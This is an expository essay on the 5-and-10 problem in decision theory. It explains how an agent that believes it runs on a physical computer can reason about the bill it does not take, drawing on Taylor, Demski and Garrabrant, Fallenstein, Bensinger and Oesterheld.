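# The 5-and-10 problem for an agent that runs on a computer

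## What is the 5-and-10 problem, and what changes when the agent is part of the physical world?

The 5-and-10 problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose among its options. An agent can take a 5 dollar bill or a 10 dollar bill, cares only about how much money it gets, and knows what both bills are worth. Obviously it should take the 10. The puzzle is to write down reasoning that reliably leads to that choice once the agent knows that it is a physical object whose internal mechanism will produce one of the two actions and not the other. The problem grew out of discussions on the web forum LessWrong and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and most work on it concerns agents that are computer programs. In 2020 Jessica Taylor, posting as jessicata, gave an account of the choice for an agent that believes it runs on a particular computer.

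### The choice without a computer

In Taylor's version the agent stands before a table with the two bills on it and picks one up. A reward signal follows: 5 if the agent took the 5, 10 if it took the 10. The agent can read two beliefs straight off this description:

- If I pick up the 5, I will then receive a reward of 5.
- If I pick up the 10, I will then receive a reward of 10.

These are action-consequence beliefs, which have the form "if I take this action, I will then observe that". To turn them into a decision, Taylor uses the simplest rule, which is to choose the policy that the agent believes will return the most reward. A policy specifies an action for every possible history of observations. With a single choice and nothing to learn beforehand, there are only two policies, "take the 5" and "take the 10", and the agent takes the 10. Taylor concedes that her rule becomes ambiguous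 when the agent only partly knows the consequences, but here the agent knows them fully.

The agent takes the 10, so one of its two beliefs is about something that never happens, and it never learns from experience what taking the 5 would have brought. Taylor sees no defect in this, because as long as it is possible for the agent to take the 5, doing so would test the belief, and a belief that an observation could refute has a clear meaning. Much of this argument depends on what "possible" means.

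### Outside the world and inside it

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems by two MIRI researchers, uses two characters to show the trouble with that word. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game, which is a function from button presses to pictures. He may not know which game he is playing, but for any given game he can work out what every sequence of presses would yield. He never has to think about himself, because the game does not contain him. Choosing means finding the action *a* for which *f*(*a*), the reward that the game returns for *a*, is largest. If the two bills were on his screen, *f*(5) would be 5 and *f*(10) would be 10. He could swap one button press for the other, hold everything else fixed, and compare the rewards.

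Emmy is part of the environment in which she acts, and she has no function that takes her possible actions as inputs. Which bill she takes is a fact about that environment, like the position of the table. She will take only one of the bills, and Demski and Garrabrant find it unclear what it even means for her to choose an action that is better than the rest.

Standard theory mostly describes Alexei. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner, weighs every computable environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI itself is not computable, so it can never be part of an environment that it considers. Emmy is an *embedded* agent. Demski and Garrabrant list four features that set such agents apart: they have no well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and are made of the same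 sort of parts as everything around them. Emmy's size hardly matters when she is only choosing between two bills. The 5-and-10 problem comes from her ability to reason about herself as part of the world.

Suppose Emmy is a computer program. Her source code (the program text that the computer executes) and her inputs together determine which bill she takes. If she can analyse programs, including her own, she may be able to work out before acting that she will take the 10. She then knows that "I take the 5" is false. She still needs a sensible answer to what would follow from taking the 5, because she can only conclude that the 10 is better by comparing it with the 5. Taylor calls the step from Alexei's situation to Emmy's *naturalising* the decision problem, which means restating it so that the agent is a physical thing, subject to the same laws as the rest of the world.

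### What "if I take the 5" can mean

Whether Emmy can answer depends on how she reads the "if" in her two beliefs.

She might read it as a conditional probability. Under evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the action that it would be gladdest to learn it had chosen. It rates each action by the reward that it expects on the condition that it takes that action. Demski and Garrabrant point out what happens to this calculation when the agent is certain of its own behaviour. If Emmy gives "I take the 5" a probability of zero, then

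P(reward 5 | take 5) = P(reward 5 and take 5) / P(take 5) = 0/0,

which is no number at all. She has nothing to set against the 10.

Emmy could read "if P then Q" as a material conditional, which means "not P, or Q" and is therefore true whenever P is false. If she takes the 10, then "if I take the 5, I get 5" is true, but so is "if I take the 5, I get a million". The LessWrong wiki entry *5 and 10* sketches an agent that makes a mistake because of this. It looks for statements of the form "if I do X, my utility is *y*" and acts on the one with the highest *y*. ("Utility" is the number the agent tries to make large, here dollars.) The agent notes that 10 is more than 5 and infers that it will never take the 5. Since "I take the 5" is then false, it infers that taking the 5 brings any sum at all, and so it takes the 5.

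The sketch contradicts itself, since the agent ends up doing what it had just proved it would never do. A reasoner that proves only true statements cannot follow those steps. The wiki entry allows for this, saying that whether an algorithm is vulnerable depends on what it can deduce about itself. A harder case is an agent that takes the 5 and believes that if it takes the 10, it will get a low payoff. As a material conditional, this belief is true because the agent does not take the 10.

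Emmy seems to want a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened had something false been true. In a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, Gary Drescher gave the example of an agent in a deterministic virtual world, with fruit on one side and a cliff on the other. The agent stays away from the cliff because it has considered what would happen if it stepped off, so the counterfactual is useful even though the "if" part never comes true.

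Causal decision theory builds on claims of this kind: an agent chooses the act that would have the best outcome, were the agent to perform it. In the version by the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, which Dorst sets out, the value of an act A is

U(A) = Σᵢ prob(A □→ Sᵢ) · D(Sᵢ),

where A □→ Sᵢ is the counterfactual "if I did A, state Sᵢ would obtain" and D(Sᵢ) is how desirable that state is. For the two bills this gives 5 and 10, provided that the agent believes the right counterfactuals.

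That proviso is harder to meet than it looks. Suppose that the laws of nature are deterministic and that Emmy in fact takes the 10. As McNamara explains in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, the standard theory of counterfactuals implies that if she had taken the 5, then either something would have violated the laws or the distant past would have been different. Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, finds both options unattractive, because it seems true that a different choice would neither have broken a law nor changed the initial conditions of the universe. McNamara reports that several authors have turned this problem into full counterexamples to causal decision theory, though it may seem remote from the question of how much money Emmy would be holding.

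The problem is even worse for a program, because given Emmy's source code and inputs, it is logically impossible for her to take the 5, just as it is impossible for 2 and 2 to add up to 5. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein call a counterfactual with a logically impossible premise a "counterpossible", and argue that a decision theory for embedded agents needs counterpossibles.

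A commenter under the post *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* considers the problem less fundamental than this. The commenter sees a quite specific bug: people wanted to reuse proof systems, so they used the logical "if" in place of the counterfactual "if", and they should not be surprised that the substitute has limits. This seems right for agents that reason by material conditionals. But Emmy still needs the counterfactual "if", and we still need an account of what it means for an agent whose own code excludes the alternative.

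### Why a person has no trouble

Konstantin Surkov, a reader of MIRI's blog, told Demski and Garrabrant that humans reason about their own actions and still pick the 10 with no difficulty. He asked which part of the human process is hard to formalise. The exchange also appears on LessWrong, in the comments on *Decision Theory* (abramdemski and Garrabrant, 2018), an earlier version of the argument ("abramdemski" is Demski's user name).

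Demski replied by asking how you would work out the consequences of picking the 5 if you were already sure you would pick the 10. This is easy if you can separate yourself from the world and think only of external consequences, since you would have 5 dollars. If you include yourself, you run into contradictions, because you know that taking the 5 is not the sort of thing you would do. You may then predict something absurd, such as that you would have to be blind. In your case the absurdity does no harm, since you are taking the 10 anyway.

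An agent can also be in the reverse position, where it takes the 5, knows that it takes the 5, and has absurd expectations about the 10 that keep it from seeing that it should switch. Demski thought it hard for a human to end up in this position but much easier for a formal reasoner, particularly one that reasons fully about itself as a natural part of the world, with no built-in division between itself and everything else.

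Demski offers the part of this answer about human beings as a guess. If it is right, people succeed because they habitually leave themselves out of their model of the world. That doesn't much help a designer who wants an agent's model to include everything, including the agent itself.

Another commenter, Shmi, proposed that an agent could simply examine its own algorithm, see that it leads to the 10, and stop. It wouldn't need to ask what happens if it takes the 5, because an agent that took the 5 would be a different agent. Vladimir Nesov replied that the reasoning at issue is the reasoning that could contribute to the decision. An agent that examines its algorithm and may act on the result needs a response ready for each result it might get, including "you take the 5". Nesov's argument is stronger, because examining the algorithm can't reveal a choice unless some part of the algorithm compares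 the bills.

### Where the problem comes from

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) asked readers of LessWrong to imagine being a decision algorithm that has its own source code and a string of bits containing all its memories and sensory data, and must choose an output. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, then proposed a theory in which an agent chooses as though it controlled the output of the abstract computation it carries out. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post that August, Drescher described an early form of the 5-and-10 problem that used numbered actions instead of bills, with each action Aᵢ worth *i*. The agent has found that A₇ is worth 7 and next considers A₆. It reasons that it maximises utility and already knows of an action worth 7, so if it chooses A₆, then A₆ must be worth at least 7, even though A₆ is actually worth 6.

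Drescher observed that the inference is sound and that the contradiction comes from the false premise that the agent chooses A₆. To avoid the contradiction, the agent has to set aside something it knows. If it sets aside the fact that it maximises utility, A₆ keeps its value of 6. If it sets aside the value of A₆, it can conclude that A₆ is worth 7 or more. Drescher took this to be the general problem of counterfactuals, namely which facts to hold fixed and which to let vary, and he thought different decision theories correspond to different answers. The wiki entry gives the same reasoning with bills. The agent reasons that it is a money-optimiser, so if it chooses the 5, the 5 must be more money than the 10, and therefore it should choose the 5.

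In August 2010, *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (Slepnev, 2010) introduced proofs to the problem, with the agent and its world written as two deterministic programs. The program agent() returns a number that stands for an action, and world() calls agent() and returns the resulting utility. For each action, the agent looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take this action, the utility is such-and-such". It then takes the action with the highest proven utility. With the two bills, the agent is meant to prove that taking the 5 gives a utility of 5 and taking the 10 gives a utility of 10.

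Benja Fallenstein explained what can go wrong in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a short note from a December 2013 MIRI workshop. The "if" in these proofs is the material conditional, which is true whenever its first half is false. So if the agent takes the 5, the statement "if I take the 10, the utility is 1" is true. Fallenstein remarks that there is no obvious inconsistency in the agent proving this statement and taking the 5 because of it. Slepnev had already constructed an agent that does this, and taking the 5 makes the proved statement true.

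Fallenstein's note also shows that much of the trouble comes from comparing actions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had described an agent that takes an action only if it has proved that the action achieves some fixed goal, say a utility of at least 7. Its choice never depends on the value of an action it does not take, so the "if" statement it relies on always has a true first half and the problem does not arise. Realistic agents can rarely prove that an action is the best one, but that does not make them all immune. Fallenstein's counterexample is an agent with a fallback option, which it abandons only when it can prove that some other action does better. That agent needs a number for both actions, and with the 10 as its fallback it can wrongly conclude that the 5 is better and take it.

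Demski and Garrabrant cite Fallenstein's note for the example and made it the central example in their section on action counterfactuals. The agent in Taylor's 2020 posts again compares both bills. In one post she argued that an agent can regard its choice as free while believing that it runs on a physical computer. In the follow-up she applied this to a series of decision problems, starting with the 5-and-10. She thinks the difficulty lies in the details of how one naturalises the problem. Both the bills and the computer, which she calls C, may obey physical laws. The agent then recovers its two beliefs about the bills through its beliefs about C.

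## What does it mean to say that an agent runs on a computer?

Taylor's treatment of the two bills depends on the agent's belief that it runs on C. The agent begins with only its own observations and actions, and it has to build its beliefs about physics, including the physics of C, from what it can test with them. So it can't start from the ordinary meaning of "I run on C", which is that C executes its program. It needs a meaning that it could check for itself.

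### The computer C

Taylor models C as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a fixed table of rules. At each time, C has tape contents, an internal state, an input and an output. The input comes from a sensor such as a camera, and the output goes to an actuator such as a motor. For simplicity, Taylor treats observations and actions as symbols from a finite alphabet. In the 5-and-10 problem, "pick up the 5" and "pick up the 10" would be two of the action symbols, and the motor would move an arm.

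She also supposes that C keeps a log of all its past tapes, states, inputs and outputs, which the agent can look up. The agent can then test claims about C as it would test claims about any other object. Suppose the agent believes that C follows the rules of a particular Turing machine M. Those rules fix what must come after any tape and state, so the agent can search the log for a step that breaks them. It can only check situations that C is able to get into, because no log could show what C would do from a state it can never reach.

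All of this concerns C alone. C could follow M's rules perfectly in a locked room that has nothing to do with the agent.

### What would refute "I run on C"

To connect the agent with C, Taylor borrows from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific hypothesis must be refutable by observation. She calls a hypothesis falsifiable if, were it false, the agent could adopt some policy that would expose it. "If someone strikes this match, it will light" is falsifiable for an agent that can strike the match and see the result, but not for one that can't reach it. An agent may also believe unfalsifiable things, but Taylor gives "I run on C" a precise meaning, as she does the beliefs about the bills, by specifying what would refute it.

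"I run on C" is false if either of these conditions holds:

- **Mismatch of observation:** there is a policy that the agent could adopt, and a time *t*, such that under this policy the agent would observe O at time *t* while C's input at *t* was something other than O.
- **Mismatch of action:** there is a policy that the agent could adopt, and a time *t*, such that under this policy the agent would take action A at time *t* while C's output at *t* was something other than A.

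To demonstrate a mismatch, the agent follows the policy until time *t*, looks up C's input and output for that time, and compares them with what it observed and did. If neither condition holds, the agent *effectively runs on C*.

Suppose that an agent faces an empty table, someone puts down the two bills, and a reward signal arrives one step after the agent chooses. Afterwards the agent looks up the log of a nearby computer and sets it beside its own memories:

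| Time | Agent observes | C's input | Agent's action | C's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty table | empty table | wait | wait |
| 2 | two bills | two bills | pick up the 10 | pick up the 10 |
| 3 | reward 10 | reward 10 | wait | wait |

Everything matches, so the hypothesis survives. With a different computer, the comparison might come out like this:

| Time | Agent observes | C's input | Agent's action | C's output |
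|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty table | empty table | wait | wait |
| 2 | two bills | two bills | pick up the 10 | pick up the 5 |
| 3 | reward 10 | reward 5 | wait | wait |

The actions differ at time 2, and the observations differ at time 3. Either mismatch is enough to refute the hypothesis. Perhaps this computer was controlling an arm at another table.

A log with no mismatches doesn't prove that the agent runs on C, though. Suppose a machine sends "pick up the 10" whenever two bills appear, whatever the agent chooses. If the agent takes the 10, this machine leaves the log in the first table. But the agent could have adopted the policy of taking the 5, and then its action at time 2 would have differed from the machine's output. Taylor's definition requires a match under every policy the agent could adopt, including those it never follows, so the agent does not effectively run on this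 machine.

If "I run on C" meant only that the logs have matched so far, an agent that takes the 10 could infer nothing about what C would output if the agent took the 5. In Taylor's sense, the belief covers both choices. Like any general law, it goes beyond the evidence, and the agent holds it as a conjecture that it could have refuted by choosing differently. This will not satisfy someone who thinks that a deterministic C leaves the agent only one possible policy. For them, "all possible policies" means only the policy that the agent follows, so the machine that always picks the 10 passes the test.

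### What the definition leaves open

Taylor doesn't claim that her two conditions fully capture the meaning of "I run on C", which is why she adds the word "effectively". The conditions rule out nearly every object in the world, but some odd ones still satisfy them.

They put no constraint on how a computer gets from its inputs to its outputs. Caspar Oesterheld's *Naturalized induction*, a post about how agents locate themselves in the world, gives the example of merge sort and insertion sort, two methods of sorting a list that always return the same result but take different steps. If two computers received the same inputs and differed only in the steps they took to the same outputs, an agent that effectively ran on one would effectively run on the other.

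A device could even pass without computing anything. If we count only the camera feed as input, a recorder that receives the same feed as C and copies C's output signal at every step matches the agent under every policy. The agent could still tell the recorder from C by testing a different hypothesis, that the device follows the rules of some Turing machine, since the recorder's outputs wouldn't follow from its own tape and state.

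Taylor allows an agent to run effectively on several computers, because meeting the conditions for one does not prevent it from meeting them for another. She sees this as the natural way to handle one agent with several identical physical copies. Extra copies matter to the 5-and-10 problem only if their outputs affect the reward. The agent and C can also stop matching, for instance if the agent sets up a circuit that fixes C's output in advance.

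In *Subjective implication decision theory in critical agentialism*, the follow-up post that discusses the two bills, Taylor describes the agent as "metaphysically distinct" from any computation, so she doesn't identify it with C or with C's program. She deliberately departs from Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory on this point. If an agent is identical with a computation, what it does is a logical fact, like the result of a sum, and to consider another action it has to imagine changing that fact. Taylor finds it unclear what that would mean. Her agent needs only beliefs of the form "if I do this, C does that", and it can hold those without being C.

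The drawback of Taylor's definition is that it doesn't explain agency itself or how a computer gives rise to it. Taylor starts with something that observes and acts, and asks which machines it matches. Drescher instead starts with a deterministic machine and asks when its workings amount to making a choice. When a reader asked Taylor whether her approach was a kind of idealism, she said that she was not claiming that everything is mental, and compared her approach to Bayesianism, which also starts from the perspective of a given subject.

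### Bridge hypotheses

The belief "I effectively run on C" is an example of what Rob Bensinger, writing up ideas of Yudkowsky's, calls a bridge hypothesis. A bridge hypothesis links an agent's experience to something in its model of the physical world. The agent needs this link because its experience and its physical model are in different formats. Its visual data may be a grid of colours while its physics describes atoms, and the description of an atom doesn't include whether that atom is part of the red the agent now sees.

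Bensinger's example is an imaginary agent called Cai, which sees colours in groups of four and tries to predict the next group. Cai supposes that it is the central tile of a three-by-three grid. Each tile is white, black or grey and changes according to fixed laws, and the four colours correspond to the tiles south, west, north and east of Cai. To make a prediction, Cai needs both the laws of the tiles and a bridge from tiles to colours, for example that black looks cyan, white looks yellow and grey looks magenta.

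Bensinger gives Cai two theories that fit everything it has seen. One has this simple bridge and complicated laws, while the other has a more complicated bridge and simpler laws. They disagree about what Cai will see next, so Cai can't ignore the bridge and look only for the simplest physics. If it allows bridges of any complexity, it can explain all its experience with a universe consisting of a single apricot, where each atom has its own link to some complex experience. If it insists on the simplest bridge, it will conclude that the world is made of objects shaped just like its experiences.

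Bridges can also connect decisions to movements. Taylor's hypothesis includes both kinds, since it links the agent's observations to C's input and its actions to C's output.

Bensinger wants these links to be hypotheses that evidence can make more or less probable. Designers could instead build them in as axioms, but they may be mistaken about how the hardware produces the agent's data, and the hardware may change. Humans had to discover such links for themselves. Aristotle thought the brain cooled the blood, and people learned otherwise by examining the brains of others and inferring that they had the same organ in their own heads.

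Taylor's bridge is rather rigid by Bensinger's standards. He criticises models that keep the agent outside its world, as Alexei is outside his game, because an agent with such a model can't consider that an anvil might fall on its hardware. Taylor's agent does better, since it thinks of C as a physical object that an anvil could crush. But her definition pairs each of the agent's observations and actions with one of C's, step by step, and it is unclear what the agent's actions would match once C stopped working. This hardly matters if nothing happens to C between the agent seeing the bills and picking one up.

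*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes a game in which matching inputs and outputs would not be enough. A box holds ten prizes. The agent can take one prize, or it can do a very long computation to crack the box open and take all ten. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. The agent can therefore get all ten only if its hardware stays cool enough during the computation. Two computers with the same inputs and outputs up to that point could end up with different rewards. To play well, the agent would have to know how C arrives at its outputs as well as what they are. In the 5-and-10 problem, the reward depends only on which bill the agent takes.

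One of Bensinger's readers objected that bridge hypotheses are a matter of efficiency, not logical necessity, because infinitely many models fit the same experience equally well. An agent can indeed choose between two bills without modelling its hardware, as Taylor's agent does before she naturalises the problem. But once its model describes C and the bills as physical objects, the agent needs some link between its choice and what those objects do.

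### How an agent could find its own computer

Suppose there are several computers in the room and the agent can read all their logs. Taylor's conditions suggest that it can narrow down which one it runs on by acting in some irregular pattern and ruling out every computer whose log shows a different pattern. You do something similar when you jiggle a mouse to find your cursor among several on a screen.

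The philosopher Ruth Millikan similarly holds that a thinker has an "active self-name", which names a person whom the thinker knows "how to manipulate directly", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Self-Consciousness*. In Taylor's account, "my action" is the closest thing to such a name. "C" differs from an active self-name because an agent can sensibly doubt that it runs on C, and C's log may show that the doubt is correct. It is barely coherent for me to believe that I am not the person my active self-name picks out, because I would be believing that I am not me.

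The procedure assumes that the agent can already recognise a computer and tell which of its signals are the input and output. Oesterheld suspects that claims about which physical process implements which algorithm are neither objectively true nor objectively false, since there seems to be no way to test them. He illustrates the problem with five equally likely models of the world. Two contain no agents, one contains agents but none that observes what you are observing, and the other two each contain exactly one agent that does. You can discard the first three and give each of the others a probability of one half. This works only if you can tell which parts of a physical world are agents making that observation, but the observation is something like a string of symbols, while the models describe atoms or cells in a grid.

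Soares runs into the same difficulty when he tries to define what it means for an agent to learn well about a world that contains it. The definition has to specify which worlds an algorithm could be in, and that requires saying what it means for a world to "embed" an algorithm. He reports that intuitions about this have been hard to formalise.

Taylor's definition addresses part of Oesterheld's worry. Given a sensor and an actuator, she asks whether C's signals match what the agent observes and does, not whether C implements the agent's algorithm. The agent can test for this match. Someone still has to decide which wire carries the output and which voltage stands for "pick up the 10". With an arm in front of two bills, the natural choice is whichever signal makes the arm reach for the 10. An agent whose model contained only atoms would have to find C among them before it could test for the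 match.

Oesterheld considers a criterion close to Taylor's, under which a physical process implements a program to the extent that its results correlate with the program's output. He thinks this goes in the right direction, but rejects it as a way of finding oneself because processes with the same results, like the two sorting methods, might have quite different "subjective experiences". Taylor's claim is weaker and avoids this objection, because effectively running on C implies nothing about what happens inside C.

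The choice of criterion can affect what an agent should do. In Oesterheld's problem *One Button Per Agent*, two similar agents with the same goals sit in separate rooms, each with a button. Agent 1's button creates 1 unit of value and agent 2's button creates −50. You know that agent 1 is an instance of you. If agent 2 is also an instance of you, you shouldn't press, because your button may be the one that creates −50. If it isn't, causal decision theory recommends pressing. Evidential decision theory still recommends against pressing if the two agents' choices are strongly correlated, because if you press, agent 2 probably will too, for a total of −49.

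*One Button Per World* places the two rooms in two possible worlds, only one of which is real. If the agent in world 2 would be an instance of you, both theories imply that you shouldn't press. Otherwise, you can infer from your own existence that world 2 isn't real, so pressing is safe.

Taylor's conditions give a fairly strict answer in *One Button Per Agent*. If agent 2's computer would diverge from you under any policy you could adopt, you do not effectively run on it. The conditions help less in *One Button Per World*, because if world 2 isn't real, it contains no log you could look up. *Subjective implication decision theory in critical agentialism* has a similar problem with a predictor whose accuracy relates the two outcomes of a coin toss. The two outcomes can't both happen in the same world, so Taylor can't state the predictor's accuracy as a falsifiable claim, and she changes the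 problem so that the prediction comes before the toss.

Oesterheld also explores a way for the agent to avoid having to find itself in its world-models. The agent adds a fictional, non-physical copy of itself to every world-model, called a "logical zombie" (Fallenstein's term), and pretends to be certain that it is this copy. It then judges each action by what the copy's choice would indicate about the physical processes that correlate with the copy, without having to decide which of those processes is its own. As a result, though, it never presses the button in *One Button Per World*, even if world 2 obviously contains nothing that reasons as it does. The approach also doesn't help causal decision theory, because a non-physical copy has no physical influence, so all its actions would look equally good. Oesterheld adds that the evidential version inherits the 5-and-10 problem, which makes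 sense because the agent must still assign a value to taking the bill it won't take.

A reader of Bensinger's post described another approach, for an agent that knows its own source code. The agent has a program for the whole world, which doesn't mark any part of the world as the agent. It tries to prove statements of the form "if my program maps inputs to outputs in this way, the world behaves in that way". To prove one, it may have to find events in the world that depend on each other exactly as its program's outputs depend on its inputs, and in doing so it finds its own transistors. Under *Naturalized induction*, a commenter argued that updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses what its source code will do for every possible input, had included this kind of solution from the start. Both suggestions require the agent to know its program, whereas Taylor's agent can use C's log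 instead.

Oesterheld doubted that there is an objective fact about whether an algorithm exists somewhere. Another commenter objected that there would then be no fact about whether agents exist, and so no objectively correct decision theory. Oesterheld accepted some relativism and suggested that decision theories might be like axioms or ultimate goals, which have no further justification. The commenter replied that a starting point can be right or wrong even if nobody can prove it. That seems correct, but it doesn't help an agent find the right one.

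Taylor assumes that her agent already has a falsifiable belief that it runs on at least one computer, C, so it doesn't have to solve all this before it picks up a bill. That is a reasonable assumption for a problem with one arm and two bills, but the belief could still be false. Suppose that the machine that always sends "pick up the 10" controls the arm, and the agent mistakes it for its own computer. The agent will wrongly expect to end up with the 5 if it chooses the 5, and because it chooses the 10, it will never discover the mistake.

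## How do beliefs about the computer's output become beliefs about which bill is taken?

An agent that believes it runs on C can infer C's output from what it selects. But that output is only a signal on a wire. To recover the belief "if I pick up the 10, I will then receive a reward of 10", the agent also has to know what the signal does to the hand and what reward follows when the hand holds a bill.

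### The derivation

In Taylor's view, a realistic agent should treat C's output, and not its own action, as the immediate cause of a bill leaving the table. Her derivation therefore goes through C. For the 5 it runs as follows:

1. If I select "pick up the 5" at time *t*, C outputs "pick up the 5" at time *t*. (matching)
2. If C outputs "pick up the 5" at time *t*, the hand holds the 5 at some time between *t* and *t* + *k*. (wiring)
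3. Therefore, if I select "pick up the 5" at time *t*, the hand holds the 5 at some time between *t* and *t* + *k*.
4. If the hand holds the 5, I then receive a reward of 5. (reward)
5. Therefore, if I select "pick up the 5" at time *t*, I then receive a reward of 5.

And for the 10:

1. If I select "pick up the 10" at time *t*, C outputs "pick up the 10" at time *t*. (matching)
2. If C outputs "pick up the 10" at time *t*, the hand holds the 10 at some time between *t* and *t* + *k*. (wiring)
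3. Therefore, if I select "pick up the 10" at time *t*, the hand holds the 10 at some time between *t* and *t* + *k*.
4. If the hand holds the 10, I then receive a reward of 10. (reward)
5. Therefore, if I select "pick up the 10" at time *t*, I then receive a reward of 10.

Taylor writes out the first three lines and then says the agent's beliefs now resemble those of the agent without a computer. The reward premises come from the problem description.

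The matching premises come from "I run on C". That belief covers every policy the agent could adopt, so it yields both the premise for the 5 and the premise for the 10, even though the agent will act on only one of them. The wiring premises require beliefs about motors, hands and paper, because an agent could run on a computer whose output went to a lamp, and then nothing it selected would move a bill.

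The number *k* is an upper bound on how long the hand takes to pick up a bill, and it makes the wiring premise testable. If the agent believed only that the hand would hold the 5 sooner or later, an empty hand could never prove it wrong, because the hand might still get there. With a bound, the agent can wait until *t* + *k* and look. (Strictly, the premise should add that the hand picks up only that bill. Taylor takes this for granted.)

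The agent tests the matching premise by reading C's log and the wiring premise by watching the hand. But it can only find out what happens when C outputs "pick up the 5" if it can get C to output that. An agent that runs on C does this by selecting the 5, while an agent that runs on another machine might have no way to test C's wiring.

The agent can test its beliefs about only one of the bills in a single choice. Taylor still counts the beliefs about both bills, taken together, as falsifiable, because if the combination is false, at least one of its parts is false, and the agent could expose the error by selecting the bill which that part is about.

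### Choosing by implication

Under Taylor's rule, which she calls *subjective implication decision theory*, the agent adopts the policy that its beliefs imply will bring the most reward. Here its beliefs imply a reward of 5 for one policy and 10 for the other, so it selects "pick up the 10".

The rule doesn't require the implications to follow causes. In the 5-and-10 problem they do from C's output onwards, since the signal moves the hand and the hand lifts the bill. In a problem known as XOR blackmail, they don't. A blackmailer who can predict your behaviour sends you a letter only if exactly one of two things is true: your house has termites, or you will pay him when the letter arrives. Once it arrives, paying implies that you have no termites, and refusing implies that you do. Termites cost far more than the blackmailer wants, so an agent that chooses by implication pays. Causal decision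 theory recommends refusing, because paying has no effect on whether you have termites.

When a reader asked, Taylor confirmed that her agent would pay in this problem. The same reader had asked why she thought her rule differed from evidential decision theory, since both seemed to give the same answers by similar reasoning. Taylor agreed that they were quite similar. She changed her post to say that her rule agrees with evidential and timeless decision theory on the problems she considers, but differs from causal decision theory and from functional decision theory, a successor to the timeless theory. I think she was right to concede this, because the main novelty in her account is how the agent arrives at its beliefs, and the rule it then applies to them is fairly ordinary.

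Her rule ranks policies, which for a single choice between two bills is the same as ranking actions. It can matter whether the agent ranks its policies before or after it observes something. In a problem called counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a coin. On heads it asks the agent for 10 dollars, and on tails it gives the agent a million dollars if it predicted that the agent would have paid on heads. Once the agent has seen heads, its beliefs imply that it loses 10 dollars by paying and nothing by refusing, so it refuses. If it had chosen before the toss and given both outcomes equal weight, it would have valued the policy of paying at

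½ × 1,000,000 − ½ × 10 = 499,995 dollars,

and adopted it. Taylor acknowledges this inconsistency. She suspects that the way to remove it is to stop treating the agent as a single line of observations and actions through time. None of this affects the bills, because the agent learns nothing between adopting its policy and carrying it out.

### Does the chain hold?

The derivation depends on transitivity, also called the hypothetical syllogism: if P then Q; if Q then R; therefore, if P then R. Here P is "I select 'pick up the 5'", Q is "C outputs 'pick up the 5'", and R is "the hand holds the 5". Whether this inference is valid depends on what "if" means.

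For material conditionals, "if P, then R" follows from "if P, then Q" and "if Q, then R". If P is true, then Q is true, and so R is true. If P is false, "if P, then R" is automatically true, which is also why the material conditional is a poor guide to what would happen if the agent took the bill it leaves behind.

It is also valid for *strict* conditionals, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* explains. A strict conditional "if P then Q" means that Q holds in every possible situation where P holds. So if Q holds in every possible situation where P holds, and R holds in every possible situation where Q holds, then R holds in every possible situation where P holds.

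This reading fits Taylor's text best. She writes that the agent's actions "necessarily" equal C's, and her definition of running on C covers every policy the agent could adopt. We can take the possible situations to be those these policies would bring about. In every situation where the agent selects the 5, C outputs "pick up the 5", and in every situation where C outputs that, the hand holds the 5. So the hand holds the 5 in every situation where the agent selects it. This conclusion is also not vacuous, provided that the agent could adopt a policy of selecting the 5.

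Counterfactuals aren't always transitive. According to the most popular theory, developed by the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if P were true, Q would be true" means roughly that Q holds in the P-situations closest to the actual one. Adams (1965), in *Logic of Conditionals*, had already questioned transitivity for ordinary conditionals. In his example, Brown will win an election if Smith dies before polling day, and Smith will retire if Brown wins. It doesn't follow that Smith will retire if he dies before polling day.

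The argument fails because its premises concern different situations. When we accept that Smith will retire if Brown wins, we are thinking of the most likely ways for Brown to win, and Smith is alive in all of them. Brown would also win if Smith died, but that situation is less likely, and Smith could not retire in it.

The same failure could occur at the table. Suppose that the agent takes the 10. A mug stands between the hand and the 5. A technician has a button that makes C output "pick up the 5", and she came very close to pressing it. She would have moved the mug first. Now consider three counterfactuals:

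- If the agent had selected "pick up the 5", C would have output "pick up the 5". This is true, because the agent runs on C.
- If C had output "pick up the 5", the hand would have held the 5. This is true, because the likeliest way for it to happen was for the technician to press her button, and she would have cleared the path.
- If the agent had selected "pick up the 5", the hand would have held the 5. This is false, because the hand would have hit the mug.

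The agent can repair the inference by adding its own selection to the wiring premise, which becomes "if I select 'pick up the 5' *and* C outputs 'pick up the 5', the hand holds the 5." The inference from this and the matching premise is called cautious transitivity, and it is valid on the closest-situation theory. By the matching premise, C outputs "pick up the 5" in all the closest situations in which the agent selects the 5. These are therefore also the closest situations in which both things happen, so by the new premise the hand holds the 5 in all of them. With the mug in the way, the new premise is false, so the agent can't use it to reach the false conclusion.

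The converse of the matching premise is also enough: "if C were to output 'pick up the 5', I would have selected it." When P and Q each lead to the other in this way, the logics of Lewis and Stalnaker let us swap them, so whatever would follow from C's output would also follow from the agent's selection. Taylor's definition nearly supplies this converse. Among the situations that the agent's policies could bring about, C outputs "pick up the 5" in exactly those where the agent selects it. The technician breaks this correspondence because she gives C's output a source other than the agent's choice. The agent should therefore read the wiring premise as a claim about outputs that its own selections produce. This is a natural reading, and I doubt that Taylor meant anything else.

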